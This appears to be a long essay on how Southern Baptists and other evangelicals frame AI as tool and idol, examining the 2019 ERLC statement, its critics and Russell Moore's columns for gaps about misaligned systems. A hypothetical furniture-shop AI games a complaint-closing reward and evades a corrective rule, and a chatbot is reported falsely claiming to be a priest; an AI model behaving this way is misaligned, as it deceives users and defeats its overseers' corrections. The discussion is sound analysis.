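# Tool and idol: how evangelicals and other Protestants describe artificial intelligence, and what that implies for misaligned systems

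## The religious and technical terms of the debate

Since 2019 American evangelicals have described artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. They call it a tool, which people make and use and for which people alone are responsible. They also warn that it can become an idol, which in the Bible means a made thing that receives the trust or worship owed to God. Southern Baptists, who form the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, have led this work, which began with a statement of principles in April 2019. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) summarized the statement as stressing humanity's moral authority over the new technology.

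AI safety researchers use some of this vocabulary differently, and the word "agent" causes the most confusion. A pastor who denies that a machine is an agent usually means that nobody could sensibly blame it for anything, while an engineer who calls the same machine an agent usually means that it chooses its own steps towards a goal. These claims are compatible, though they can easily sound contradictory.

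### Evangelicals and the Southern Baptist Convention

Evangelicalism is a movement within Protestantism whose members worship in Baptist, Reformed, Pentecostal and many other congregations. Many of them rarely call themselves "evangelical". The usual definition, which appears in the National Association of Evangelicals' *What is an Evangelical?*, comes from the historian David Bebbington. In 1989 he named four marks of the movement: the belief that a person's life must change through being "born again", a high regard for the Bible as the ultimate authority, active mission and social reform, and an emphasis on Christ's death on the cross as the means of redemption. Historians use this list constantly but have begun to dispute it. Comment's *There Will Never Be Another Billy Graham* reports that one of them, Matthew Avery Sutton, finds it vague.

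The number of evangelicals depends on the definition. In the Pew Research Center's *2023-24 U.S. Religious Landscape Study Interactive Database* (2025), 23% of American adults identify as evangelical Protestants, and just over half of those live in the South. The National Association of Evangelicals prefers a stricter test, which requires strong agreement with four statements of belief. The first is that the Bible is the highest authority for what a person believes, and it shapes what evangelicals write about AI more than the other three do. They usually begin with Genesis and ask where a machine fits, rather than beginning with what the machines can do.

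The Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) dates from 1845. Earls reports in *Southern Baptists See Attendance and Baptism Gains Amid Membership Declines* that it had 12,331,954 members in 46,608 churches in 2025, and that nearly 4.5 million people attended worship in an average week. Membership has fallen for nineteen years in a row.

The Southern Baptist Convention's structure often confuses outsiders, because it has no bishops and no head who can settle a question of doctrine. Each congregation governs itself. The Convention's constitution disclaims authority over any other Baptist body, whether a local church, a regional association or a state convention. State conventions are separate organisations with their own annual meetings, and the Convention's *Resolution On The Autonomy Of Baptist Churches And General Bodies* also describes them as fully autonomous. A state convention can therefore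 adopt its own resolution on AI without asking the national body, and neither body's resolutions bind the other.

Strictly speaking, the national convention consists of the people who attend its annual meeting, called messengers, whom local churches choose from among their own members. Every cooperating church may send two. It may send another for each full percent of its undesignated income that it gives to convention causes, or for each $6,000, whichever yields the higher number, up to a limit of twelve. The Pathway's *WRAP-UP* (2026) reported that 11,692 messengers met in Orlando in June 2026, roughly one for every thousand Southern Baptists. Even if no church had sent more than one messenger, about three in four churches would have had none there.

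Messengers can vote on a motion, which calls for action, or on a resolution, which the Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolutions* page defines as an expression of opinion or concern. A Resolutions Committee prepares the final wording and puts it before the meeting. The Baptist Paper's *How SBC resolutions work* (2021) says that resolutions "have no actual authority". The Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings* says that a resolution records what the messengers at one meeting approved, not Southern Baptist policy, and that it cannot allocate money or govern any church. The same is true of state conventions' resolutions.

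Richard Land, who sat close to the drafting process for a quarter of a century, gives the best reason to read Southern Baptist resolutions. In The Christian Post's *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), he writes that they bind no one's conscience but are a serious indicator of where Southern Baptist consensus lies on an issue at a particular time. This seems right, though it is a consensus among people willing to travel to a two-day business meeting.

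The Southern Baptist Convention's confession of faith, the *Baptist Faith and Message 2000* (2000), has firmer standing than resolutions and statements. Changing it takes a two-thirds vote at two consecutive annual meetings, and a church must hold a faith and practice that closely identifies with it to remain in cooperation with the convention. The confession includes the doctrine that human beings bear God's image, but any church may ignore the resolutions and statements that draw conclusions about machines from that doctrine.

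Resolutions do have one practical effect, which is to guide the positions of the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the convention's public policy body and the source of the 2019 statement. The commission has existed continuously since 1947, and its own history lists two earlier names, the Social Service Commission and then the Christian Life Commission. It lobbies in Washington, files briefs in court cases and advises churches on moral questions. Messengers elect its trustees, who oversee its president. The Baptist Paper's *About the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission* (2025) explains that the commission cannot speak for local churches with authority, so it tries to reflect positions that the convention has already adopted. When messengers adopted a resolution on AI in 2023, Brent Leatherwood, then the commission's president, said it would become the cornerstone of the ERLC's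 advocacy on the subject, according to McWhorter's *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023). By June 2026, the commission had mailed churches a guide to AI, according to The Pathway's *Lenow introduced during ERLC annual meeting report* (2026). It also had a new president, Evan Lenow, who took office on June 1.

Southern Baptists disagree about whether the ERLC should exist. At the 2025 meeting, 42.84% of ballots favoured abolishing it and 56.89% favoured keeping it, according to the Biblical Recorder (2025). Abolition would have needed a majority two years in a row. The complaints were about politics, above all immigration, rather than technology. Willy Rice, the Florida pastor who moved to abolish the commission, described his motion as a way to save it by forcing reform, according to Word&Way's *Vote To Bar Churches With Women Pastors Fails Again at SBC Meeting*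 (2025). A year later the messengers elected him president of the convention. Because of this disagreement, a paper from the ERLC is good evidence of what Southern Baptist ethicists think, but somewhat weaker evidence of the views of the denomination's members as a whole.

### The image of God and the rule over creation

In Genesis 1:26–27 God makes human beings in his own image and likeness, a description the text applies to no other creature. The text does not explain what the image consists of, and theologians have interpreted it in different ways. According to Middleton's *Image of God* (2016), the second-century bishop Irenaeus took "image" to mean rationality and freedom, and "likeness" to mean a moral similarity to God that sin corrupted and Christ restores.

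An account of that kind ties the image of God to capacities, which a machine might one day match. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution that messengers adopted in 2023, criticises ideas of humanity that rest on "human capacities rather than in divinely granted ontological status". Ontological status means what a thing is, as opposed to what it can do. On this view, a newborn child bears the image fully before it can reason, and no program bears it, however well it reasons. The resolution also predicts that new technologies will surpass human ability in particular ways. This prediction is consistent with its account of human worth, which does not depend on outperforming machines.

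In the next verse, Genesis 1:28, God tells the first human beings to fill the earth, subdue it and rule over its animals. Theologians often call this the dominion mandate or the cultural mandate. Bible Gateway's encyclopedia entry *Nature of Man* describes a human sovereignty over nature analogous to God's own, and adds that man is above all morally accountable to God. This rule is thus delegated, closer to a steward's than to an owner's. Evangelicals place technology under the same mandate. The 2019 statement, as quoted in Deseret News' *What faith groups have to add to debates on artificial intelligence*, treats the development of technology as part of the creative nature that God gave human beings.

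According to these two doctrines, God made human beings answerable to him for what they do and put them in charge of the rest of creation, including whatever they build from it. Together, the doctrines imply that the people who make and use a machine must answer for any harm it does and cannot pass the blame to it. In the words of the Southern Baptist Convention's resolution, "we alone, as distinct moral agents created by God" bear moral responsibility for developing and using these tools.

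The image of God is not enough to justify the word "alone". Christian tradition recognises moral agents that are not human, since it holds Satan and the fallen angels guilty. Southern Baptists agree, and their confession traces the first human sin to Satan's temptation. Lacking the image of God therefore does not by itself show that something lacks responsibility. The argument works better with the added premise that only God can create a being that answers to him. The resolution comes close to this when it describes moral agents as "created by God" and confesses that God alone has the power to create life. On that premise, machines cannot be moral agents however capable they become, because people create them. The position is coherent, but the resolution offers little to persuade a reader who does not share the premise.

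The Southern Baptist Convention's confession teaches that since the fall of the first human beings, everyone inherits a nature inclined towards sin. The 2023 resolution applies this to AI, saying that the Fall has affected its development and use. Evangelicals therefore already have an explanation for harm from AI, since they expect people to do wrong with powerful tools, as people always have.

### Three meanings of "agency"

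In the first sense, an agent is a being that God or other people can rightly hold morally responsible for what it does. We praise, blame, punish and forgive such a being. When an adult drives through a red light, the moral agent is the driver, not the car. Southern Baptist texts on AI use this sense when they call human beings moral agents.

A second meaning is conscious will. An agent in this sense feels its wants and experiences its decisions as its own. A two-year-old who reaches for a biscuit after her father has said no has a conscious will, but few people would hold her morally responsible. The Southern Baptist confession allows for this difference between having a will and being morally responsible, since it says that people become transgressors "as soon as they are capable of moral action", which implies an earlier time when they are not.

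The third meaning is goal-directed behaviour, or selecting actions because they lead to some result. A chess program, for example, compares the positions that its possible moves would lead to and plays the move that gives it the best chance of winning. If its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. Calling the program an agent in this sense describes how it picks its moves and leaves open whether it feels anything or whether anyone should blame it for the result.

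In ordinary speech we don't separate these meanings because they occur together in a healthy adult. A burglar, for example, has a goal, knows that he wants it and deserves blame for pursuing it. Most of our words for action, such as "try", "want", "decide" and "deceive", developed to describe cases like his. When a writer applies one of these words to a machine, it helps to check which of the three meanings the writer needs.

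### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Safety researchers sort the dangers of AI by their causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems with broad abilities at or above the human level), divides these dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm. To illustrate the other three, suppose a furniture shop uses an AI system to answer customer complaints.

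Misuse is harm caused by a person directing a system towards a harmful end. For example, a shop manager might instruct a system to tell customers that they have no legal right to a refund, which he knows to be false. The system does exactly what he intends, and the wrong lies in his intention.

An accident, which the paper calls a mistake, is unintended harm caused by an error or a fault. For example, a customer writes the date of purchase with the day before the month. The system reads the month first, treats the guarantee as expired and refuses a valid claim. Neither the manager nor the system was aiming at that outcome.

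Misalignment means that a system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Suppose a shop wants satisfied customers, and its engineers train a system by rewarding it whenever the number of open complaints falls. The system learns to close complaints without resolving them. When the engineers add a rule against closing unread messages, it sends each customer a meaningless reply before closing the complaint. The system is competently doing something nobody wanted, although no part has broken down and no one has given a wicked order.

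This small example shows why researchers distinguish misalignment from accidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that mistakes involve no adversary, so standard engineering practices such as testing can drastically reduce them. Once engineers find the confusion over dates, they can correct it, and nothing will try to get around the correction. In misuse, the adversary is the person giving the orders, while in serious misalignment it is the system itself, which keeps choosing actions that lead to its goal after people have tried to block them.

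Reducing the risk of misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the view that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but argue that aligned AGI also brings a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want will do it for bad people too. They judge that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely, though in principle some approaches need not. If they are right, preparing only for wicked users or only for disobedient machines leaves a serious danger unaddressed.

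Evangelical writers say that AI is not a moral agent, and many people take this to mean that AI is dangerous only when somebody misuses it. Does that follow, or can a Christian deny that a machine will ever answer to God for its actions and still fear that it will pursue a goal nobody gave it?

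## The 2019 evangelical statement on artificial intelligence

The ERLC released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on 11 April 2019. The signers explicitly deny that technology is a moral agent. They also list the dangers they expect from AI, so a reader can check whether the denial shaped that list.

### Drafting and release

Jason Thacker, then the ERLC's creative director and an associate research fellow, led the project under the commission's president, Russell Moore. He developed the five-page text with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). One member of the drafting committee, the Arkansas pastor Casey Hough, had worked in information technology before he entered the ministry (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette,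 2019).

At least one technologist outside the ERLC saw the text before publication. Tripp Parker, who led machine learning work at Amazon, reviewed a late draft. He was a founding expert of AI and Faith, a group that brings religious perspectives to the ethics of AI. Members of the group got to know Thacker around a conference at Seattle Pacific University in December 2018, which he could not attend, and they kept writing to each other afterwards. Parker signed the statement but also criticised it in Christianity Today on the day it came out.

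About 65 evangelical leaders initially signed the statement, and Strode (2019), in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, put the number at nearly 70 by the end of April. They included J. D. Greear, then president of the Southern Baptist Convention, the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw, and Jim Daly, president of the conservative Christian organisation Focus on the Family. Mark Galli, the editor in chief of Christianity Today, also signed, as his magazine disclosed in its report. The convention's delegates, known as messengers, never voted on the text, so it has less formal standing than a convention resolution and commits only its signatories.

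The statement was launched in the same week that the European Commission published its ethical guidelines for AI. President Trump had issued an executive order on AI in February, and Google had scrapped an AI ethics panel that spring, about a week after announcing it. The signers wrote in their preamble that they wanted the church to "proactively engage the field of AI" before the technology had affected their communities. Taylor Barkley of the libertarian Charles Koch Institute, who spoke at the launch, liked the statement's aim of reducing fear of the future, but he thought people should deal with concerns as they arrive "rather than throwing darts at whatever may come".

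### The form of the twelve articles

The preamble is followed by twelve short articles. In each, the signers make an affirmation and a denial, then list the Bible passages they rely on. An explainer that the ERLC published after the launch lists the articles' subjects. The first three cover what human beings are, what AI is and how the two relate. The next eight cover medicine, bias, sex, work, personal data, security, warfare and government policy. The last is about what AI may become.

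The denial usually rejects a conclusion that someone might draw from the affirmation's subject. In Article 7, the signers affirm that work is part of God's plan for human beings. A reader might infer that a lorry driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle has lost some of his worth, so the signers deny that a person's worth can be reduced to economic contribution. This format suits a document about what people and machines are better than it suits practical advice, because a denial can identify an error without telling anyone what to do.

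### Moral agency in the first three articles

In Article 1 of the statement, the signers affirm that God gave each person "moral agency, distinct from all creation", and they deny that anyone should assign moral agency to technology. They also deny that any technology should "be used to usurp or subvert" the rule over creation that God entrusted to humanity. The word "used" implies a user, so this denial would clearly cover a government that handed its courts over to software. The wording poorly fits software that took control of something without anyone's permission, because nobody would be using it to usurp anything.

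Article 2 contains the two descriptions of AI that evangelicals have relied on since, as a tool and as an idol. The signers treat the development of AI as a fruit of human creativity and, when people use it as God wills, as obedience to his command to steward creation. The tool description appears in their denial "that the use of AI is morally neutral", and the idol description in the next sentence, which calls AI "not worthy of man's hope, worship, or love". Thacker also warned of idolatry at the launch, where he compared modern technology to the golden calf in Exodus.

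The signers call the *use* of AI morally loaded, a point some readers missed. A columnist in The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* objected that AI is as morally neutral as a shovel and that bias enters through human use. Thacker, a Baptist, had told the launch audience nearly the same thing. He said that Scripture never condemns a tool as evil, and that "It is human beings that are evil and sinful and broken."

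A contributor to *Evangelicals Take on Artificial Intelligence*, a thread on a forum about science and religion, tested that theory by replacing "AI" in the statement with other inventions. Electric motors also demonstrate human creativity, and metallurgy can also serve God's command to steward creation. The substitution works well for Article 2 but fails at Article 3, where the signers describe AI as a tool that excels at "making determinations, which often mimics or exceeds human ability". That description would not fit a furnace. The signers still call AI a tool, but they recognise that it does something older tools did not.

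Article 3 bears most directly on agency. The signers affirm that AI may inform and aid human moral decisions, but deny that "humans can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI ever created. They most likely included "should" because people can act as though they had ceded accountability, even though, on the signers' view, they cannot actually cede it. A bank officer, for example, may tell a rejected applicant that the computer made the decision. On the signers' view, the officer is still accountable for the refusal and commits a further wrong by blaming the program. Moore had this kind of evasion in mind when, at the launch, he spoke of "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms".

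The signers then write that God will judge humanity "on the basis of our actions and that of the tools we create". They thus attribute actions to tools and hold people answerable for them. They do not explain what counts as a tool's action. It might be only a physical event, such as a crane falling on a car, or it might include the steps a system selects because they lead to some result. Either way, when the signers go on to write that technology "is not a moral agent", they deny that it has moral responsibility, but their wording does not rule out goal-directed behaviour.

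Sympathetic readers sometimes read more into the denial. In Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019), Jay Richards, a friend of several signers, wrote that they were rightly sceptical that computers could become "conscious moral agents". The word "conscious" was his addition. Richards approved of almost everything in the document, especially that it settles what human beings are before discussing machines, because he thinks most public debate about AI assumes without argument that a person is just a machine. He also noted that the signers don't distinguish "weak" AI, which performs intelligent tasks, from "strong" AI, which would have a mind.

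The ERLC itself used the term "moral agent" loosely. Its explainer describes self-driving cars as a type of "artificial moral agent", meaning a machine whose behaviour raises moral questions that its programmers have to settle in advance. This is compatible with Article 3, since humans still settle those questions. But a church member who read both documents could see a contradiction, because the statement denies that technology is a moral agent.

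### Responsibility in war and government

Article 10, on war, makes one of the statement's most concrete demands, requiring "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. "Review" could include an inquiry after a strike, so this is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike. A month earlier, António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, had gone further by calling for international law to prohibit machines with the power to kill without human involvement.

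Article 10 says that people who deploy AI systems in war bear "full moral responsibility for any actions taken by the system". The signers also deny that anyone can delegate "human agency or moral culpability in war" to AI. Suppose an army sends out a drone to destroy tanks, and it fires on a school bus instead. The commander is still responsible, because "any actions" includes those he did not order. Denying machine agency thus increases the burden on the people in charge, even for harm that nobody intended.

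The articles on security and public policy deal with deliberate wrongs that powerful human institutions commit by means of AI. The signers accept AI in policing, intelligence and surveillance but reject its use to suppress free expression. In Article 11 they affirm that government exists to protect human beings, and they deny that "governments, corporations, or any entity" should use AI to infringe God-given rights. Under Article 10, no nation or group has the right to use AI for genocide, terrorism or torture.

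### What Article 12 adds about the future

The signers made a bold forecast about AI for a group of mostly pastors and theologians writing in April 2019. In Article 12 they affirm that people will develop it "in ways that we cannot currently imagine or understand", and that some of it "will far surpass many human abilities".

The signers deny that AI will ever reach "a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value to image-bearers" or satisfy human longing for a perfect world. They also say they do not fear the future, because God knows all things and "nothing we create will be able to thwart His redemptive plan". The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's reporter took this to mean that the signers rejected a future "with machines as masters and humans as slaves", which is a stronger claim than they made. They were confident that no invention would defeat God's plan or replace humanity as the bearer of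 his image, but they did not say how much damage an invention might do before that plan is fulfilled.

Moore's comments that week show what worried the project's leaders. He said that technology and AI kept him awake at night more than any other issue. Asked about transhumanism in The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, he called its premise that machines could replicate consciousness flawed and said, "That doesn't worry me." He was more concerned about augmented reality and sex robots. In another interview he predicted that his future grandchildren might never need to learn to drive, and worried that truckers, cab drivers and delivery people would lose their work. These serious concerns are all about what obedient machines would do to human life.

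### Whether any article covers a disobedient system

No article deals with a system that acts against its makers' wishes. In the preamble, the signers locate the risk in AI "used without wisdom and care", which includes harm done through well-meaning carelessness as well as malice. Together with the articles on war, privacy and security, the phrase covers misuse and accidents that sensible people could have prevented.

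Two other passages come closer to the subject of misaligned systems. In the preamble, the signers write that people can design tools, as well as use them, in ways that dishonour God and devalue other people. A fault in a system may therefore begin with its makers, before anyone uses it. In Article 5, on bias, the signers go a little further, affirming that AI, "as a tool created by humans", will be "inherently subject to bias". A hospital's program might give worse advice about one group of patients because its training data contained few of them, even though no one wished those patients ill. So the signers accepted that a machine can do wrong things that no one chose, and they treated this as a flaw that passes from people into their tools.

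Unlike a crooked ruler, a misaligned system works around attempts to correct it, as the furniture shop's complaint system did. Under Article 3, the shop and its engineers are responsible for the cheated customers. But the statement does not warn the engineers that their first repair might fail because the system is still pursuing the wrong goal. The signers tell them to be careful, and a well-informed engineer could work out the rest from that, but someone who thinks of AI as a tool like a shovel would not know to take this kind of care.

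The signers never claim that a machine without moral agency must do as it is told, so it would be unfair to read the gap as a denial. Whether their reasoning would support that claim is a separate question. They held people responsible for "any actions" of a deployed weapon, and one could extend that principle to a duty to keep control of it, though nobody involved in the statement seems to have done so in 2019.

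### Reception among Christians in technology

Three members of AI and Faith welcomed the statement on the day of its release, but all three also criticised it. David Brenner, a lawyer, called it "a pioneering move" and thought it gave ethics a coherent basis, whereas Google and Facebook had reacted to one problem after another. He found its theology strong but thought it was "less strong on the practical issues posed by cutting edge technology". Michael Paulus, who taught information studies at Seattle Pacific University, considered it a constructive first step but wished it were more diverse "theologically as well as technologically".

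Parker's objection was the most important for the question of misalignment. He praised the signers for not pretending to have written a technical paper but found the document somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects AI development. The text supports him. In Article 2, the signers acknowledge the Fall and its consequences for "human nature and human innovation", but in half a sentence that begins with "While". The other half is about how technology can uphold human dignity.

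The signers would have come closer to the dangers they left out if they had said more about sin in the development of AI. Engineers can be proud of a system they do not understand. A company that fears its rivals may hurry a release, and managers who want good news may persuade themselves that a worrying test result means nothing. None of these people intends the harm that follows, and the customer who uses the product may be blameless. Evangelicals have a well-developed doctrine of self-deception, which the signers could have applied here without changing what they believe about machines.

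Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor who founded a group called CoCreators, told The Christian Post that the statement was an early version of what the church needed. He thought it lacked input from technologists and was short-sighted about jobs. He cited a forecast, which he attributed to the McKinsey Global Institute, that automation would bring unemployment in the United States to 11–22% by 2030. He feared that the loss of donations could halve the number of American churches within a decade. He admitted that his own denomination had done less than the Southern Baptists, since its general assembly had voted down even a proposal to study AI and automation.

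### The dispute between Swamidass and Bartlett

An evangelical scientist sharply criticized the statement in the Wall Street Journal the following month. In *Evangelicals Take on Artificial Intelligence*, Swamidass (2019) wrote that he had used AI in biology, chemistry and medicine for more than fifteen years and found the statement disappointing. He objected first to how the ERLC had made it. The statement's format resembles that of the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, a landmark evangelical declaration that 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process. The ERLC's signers, by contrast, were mostly conservative American Protestants, and almost none were experts in AI. He would have preferred religious leaders to begin with a list of questions.

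Some of Swamidass's objections concern single words. In Article 8 the signers call informed consent "requisite" for collecting personal data. Swamidass pointed out that researchers can ethically waive consent in many cases, and that a rule without exceptions would hold back life-saving work. He is right about the word, although the signers used it in passing while arguing that consent is not *enough* to make data collection ethical. The Humanist's columnist had the opposite objection to the same sentence, complaining that it would stop people from selling their own data even with full consent.

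A self-driving car may have to choose between swerving, which endangers its passengers, and hitting a pedestrian. Swamidass took the signers to reserve "moral decision-making" for humans, and he worried that this would rule out a technology that saves lives. Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, answered in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019) that Article 3 is about who deserves the blame. He argued that programmers who decide beforehand how a car should behave in an emergency have made the moral decision early and remain responsible for it. The same is true if they leave the decision to "massive quantities of data".

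Bartlett has the better reading. The final sentence of Article 3 assigns humans "the responsibility for moral decision making". This can mean that only humans may make moral decisions or that only humans must answer for what is decided, but everything before it in the article concerns accountability. The ERLC's explainer also discusses how people should program cars for unavoidable collisions, without suggesting that they shouldn't build such cars.

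Bartlett's reply is weaker on expertise. He argued in Mind Matters that the signers needed little technical knowledge because they had written almost nothing about the technology itself, only about what humans and machines are. But the signers did predict that AI would far surpass many human abilities, which is a claim about technology. Bartlett also introduced his opponent, Swamidass, only as an immunologist, although Swamidass held a post in biomedical engineering too. And his account of decisions made "ahead of time" describes a programmed rule better than it describes machine learning, in which engineers choose the data and the training method and then discover what the system does. Under his account the engineers are to blame in both cases, but knowing this would not help them predict the system's behaviour.

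Swamidass also saw a difficulty in the sentence "God alone has the power to create life." He noted that theologians traditionally use such language for God's authority over the world, and do not take it to forbid having children or making new viruses in a laboratory. Applied to AI, the sentence seemed to him to mean that artificial minds are either impossible or immoral. Before publishing, he gathered opinions in an online discussion, *The "Evangelical" Statement on AI*. One contributor said that people make babies, sometimes by in vitro fertilisation, and Christians still believe that each baby bears God's image. The contributor asked why God could not also give his image to a machine that people had made.

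This is a good question to ask anyone who argues that machines cannot be moral agents *because* humans build them. A Southern Baptist could reply that Genesis gives the image of God only to human beings, a reply that does not depend on how a machine comes into existence.

Swamidass called existing AI "mindless" and described it as an intricate series of mathematical operations. He agreed with the signers about the machines of 2019 but disagreed about whether theology could rule out a person like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Neither he nor Bartlett discussed a mindless system that pursues the wrong goal. The Humanist's columnist came nearest, since he demanded that AI be able to explain its decisions so that it would remain "a servant of humanity, not a master". He insisted that there was every reason to be terrified, but even he expected disaster from AI "in the wrong hands,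 or without careful monitoring", which is close to the signers' phrase about wisdom and care.

### Thacker's review

Thacker answered the critics before the end of 2019 in ERLC's *Nine months later*. He counted over 80 mentions of the statement in major media and reported that professors at religious and secular universities had put it on their reading lists. Employees of large technology companies had told him that it started conversations in their teams. He replied to the complaint that it was too narrow by saying that this was "by design", because the drafters had not claimed to speak for all evangelicals, much less all Christians. That is a fair defence of a document that calls itself *an* evangelical statement, although readers who saw the well-known signers might have taken it for something broader.

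Most of the criticism he received was about omissions, which he put down to the wish to keep the text short. He wrote that some of the issues it did cover, such as sexuality and "the possibility of advanced AGI systems", were "not pressing yet". The drafters included them to give Christians categories they could use when such issues arose.

In the article on sexuality, the signers condemn particular uses of AI, so a Christian can tell what they think he should do about sex robots. The article on the future contains no comparable guidance about powerful general systems. In it, the signers say such a system will never be an image-bearer or a rival to God, and they call on the church to press for humane use of AI. A Christian engineer trying to build such a system would learn how to think about its worth but not how to keep it under control.

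## AI as an idol in evangelical writing

The 2019 statement has only one sentence on idolatry, but evangelical columnists and essayists have since written about it at length. The biblical writers describe idols in more than one way, and whether a Christian who calls AI an idol has reason to fear it depends on which description applies.

### Idols and Babel in the Bible

In Psalm 115:4–8, the psalmist mocks the gods of the surrounding nations as silver and gold shaped by people, with mouths that cannot speak, eyes that cannot see and feet that cannot walk. He adds that those who make idols or trust in them become like them, unable to see or hear. So an idol can ruin a person, but only through the person's own trust in it.

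Isaiah mocks idol-making at greater length (Isaiah 44:9–20). A carpenter burns half of a tree to warm himself and cook his dinner, then carves the other half into a god and begs it to save him. He doesn't notice that both halves are the same wood because he has deceived himself.

Jeremiah compares idols to scarecrows in a cucumber field, which have to be carried because they cannot walk, and tells his readers not to fear them, since they can do neither harm nor good (Jeremiah 10:5). His advice depends on the idol being unable to do anything, so a reader who wanted to apply it to an AI system that sends emails and runs programs would first have to show that the system can do neither harm nor good.

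In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul agrees that an idol is nothing in itself (1 Corinthians 8:4), but he warns that people who sacrifice to idols are sacrificing to demons (10:20). Christians have traditionally understood demons as beings with their own wills and purposes, so on Paul's account a worshipper can be seriously harmed even though the idol itself is harmless. Paul tells the Corinthians to flee from idolatry, but this moral advice would be of limited use to someone trying to restrain a machine. Some Protestants go further than Paul and regard technology itself as a spiritual or social power.

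Revelation 13 describes an image much more alarming than Jeremiah's scarecrow. A beast gives breath to an image of another beast, and the image speaks and causes the deaths of people who refuse to worship it. An evangelical looking for a biblical precedent for a frightening machine would find a better one here than in the prophets, though even this image gets its power from the beast that gave it breath.

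In Genesis 11:1–9, the builders of Babel share one language and have bricks and bitumen. They want a tower that reaches the heavens and a name for themselves. God says that nothing they plan will now be impossible for them, then confuses their language and scatters them. The builders make no idol. The prophets mock idols because idols can do nothing, whereas God treats the builders' power as real. That power belongs entirely to the builders, since the tower itself never does anything.

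### Users, builders and the machine

People who call AI an idol may be accusing its users, its builders or the machine itself. Writers often conflate these accusations, although each has different implications for safety.

The complaint about users is that they give AI the trust they owe to God. Someone can make this complaint whatever they think AI can do, because people can idolise powerful things as well as useless ones. Isaiah condemns those who rely on Egypt's horses and chariots, which were powerful weapons, instead of God (31:1). The complaint also gives a practical reason for caution. A hospital that treats a diagnostic program as infallible will stop checking its answers, and an AI company that trusts two systems enough to let one supervise the other may not notice when they go wrong.

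Evangelical critics accuse AI's builders of trying to make a god. One can accept that charge and still fear the machine, since the builders could fail to make a god and still make something nobody can switch off. This possibility is not part of the Babel story, though it is consistent with it. A writer who focuses on the builders' pride can easily miss it, because the story ends with the builders scattered and the work abandoned.

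A Christian can believe that AI is as lifeless as Isaiah's wooden idol, in the sense of having no mind or soul, and still think it dangerous. "Lifeless" can mean that a thing has no inner life or that it has no power to affect anything. A wooden idol has neither, so the prophets had no need to separate them. A chess program presumably has no inner life, but it can still win games. Comparing AI to an idol suggests that Jeremiah's advice not to fear idols applies and that the only danger is being fooled, but that conclusion requires a further argument about what AI can do.

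### Russell Moore's columns

Russell Moore, who led the ERLC when it published the 2019 statement, had become editor in chief of Christianity Today by January 2023. Over the next three years he wrote several columns about AI, in which his worries shifted among the machine, the people who build it and the people who use it.

Moore (2023), in *AI Might Teach, But It Can't Preach*, began with a New York rabbi who delivered a sermon written by ChatGPT. His congregation, asked to guess the author, named the late Jonathan Sacks, a widely admired Jewish preacher. Moore thought a chatbot could research, write and perhaps even orate. He denied only that it could preach, because a congregation needs to hear from a fellow sinner whom God has redeemed. Parents whose son is missing in action, he wrote, should hear the news from an officer at the door rather than by text message. An advantage of this argument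 is that it does not depend on machines being bad at anything. Moore did not mention idolatry or consider systems more capable than people.

Moore was less comfortable the following year. *A New Era of AI Is Here, and the Church Is Not Ready* (2024) discusses OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o alongside the embarrassment of Father Justin, a chatbot that Catholic Answers built to explain Catholic doctrine. The chatbot told users it was a real priest who could hear confessions, and said Gatorade could be used for baptism in an emergency. Catholic Answers then removed the title "Father" and presented the chatbot as a lay theologian called Justin. Moore observed "just how difficult it is to keep an artificial intelligence orthodox" and joked about robots posting theses to the cloud.

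In these columns, Moore came closest to the problem of control when he wrote about Father Justin. An organisation with every reason to get Catholic doctrine right had built a system that taught things nobody there wanted taught. This looks more like a mistake than misalignment, since Justin apparently did nothing to resist its demotion. Moore asked why a "seemingly omniscient" machine makes so many people queasy, and whether churches were ready for people who ask a chatbot about death and guilt. He did not ask about systems that are harder to demote, though the episode could have led him to.

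In February 2025, Moore turned to technology executives, accusing them in *Tech Broligarchs Want Jesus Out of the Way* (2025) of wanting to be gods. When asked whether God exists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered "Not yet", which Moore likened to the serpent's promise in Genesis 3 that Eve will be like God. He made the same comparison with the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who claims that he can engineer his body to escape death. Moore also wrote that history is full of ruined Babels, that behind them are as many Nimrods, after the king whom Genesis 10 connects with the city, and that "they are all gone, and they cannot be rebooted."

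Moore used the phrase "existential threat" once in that column, quoting Elon Musk, who had said that human beings must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI. Moore didn't ask whether the threat was real, and went straight on to Musk's belief that we probably live in a simulation. He was afraid of the men, and was writing when, as he saw it, Musk and a few young employees had gained a veto over money that Congress had appropriated, including money to save African children from starvation and AIDS. That fear is serious, but it is a fear of misuse. A reader worried about such people can take comfort from the story of Babel, because they die and their empires fall, but can take less comfort from it about a system that might outlast its builders.

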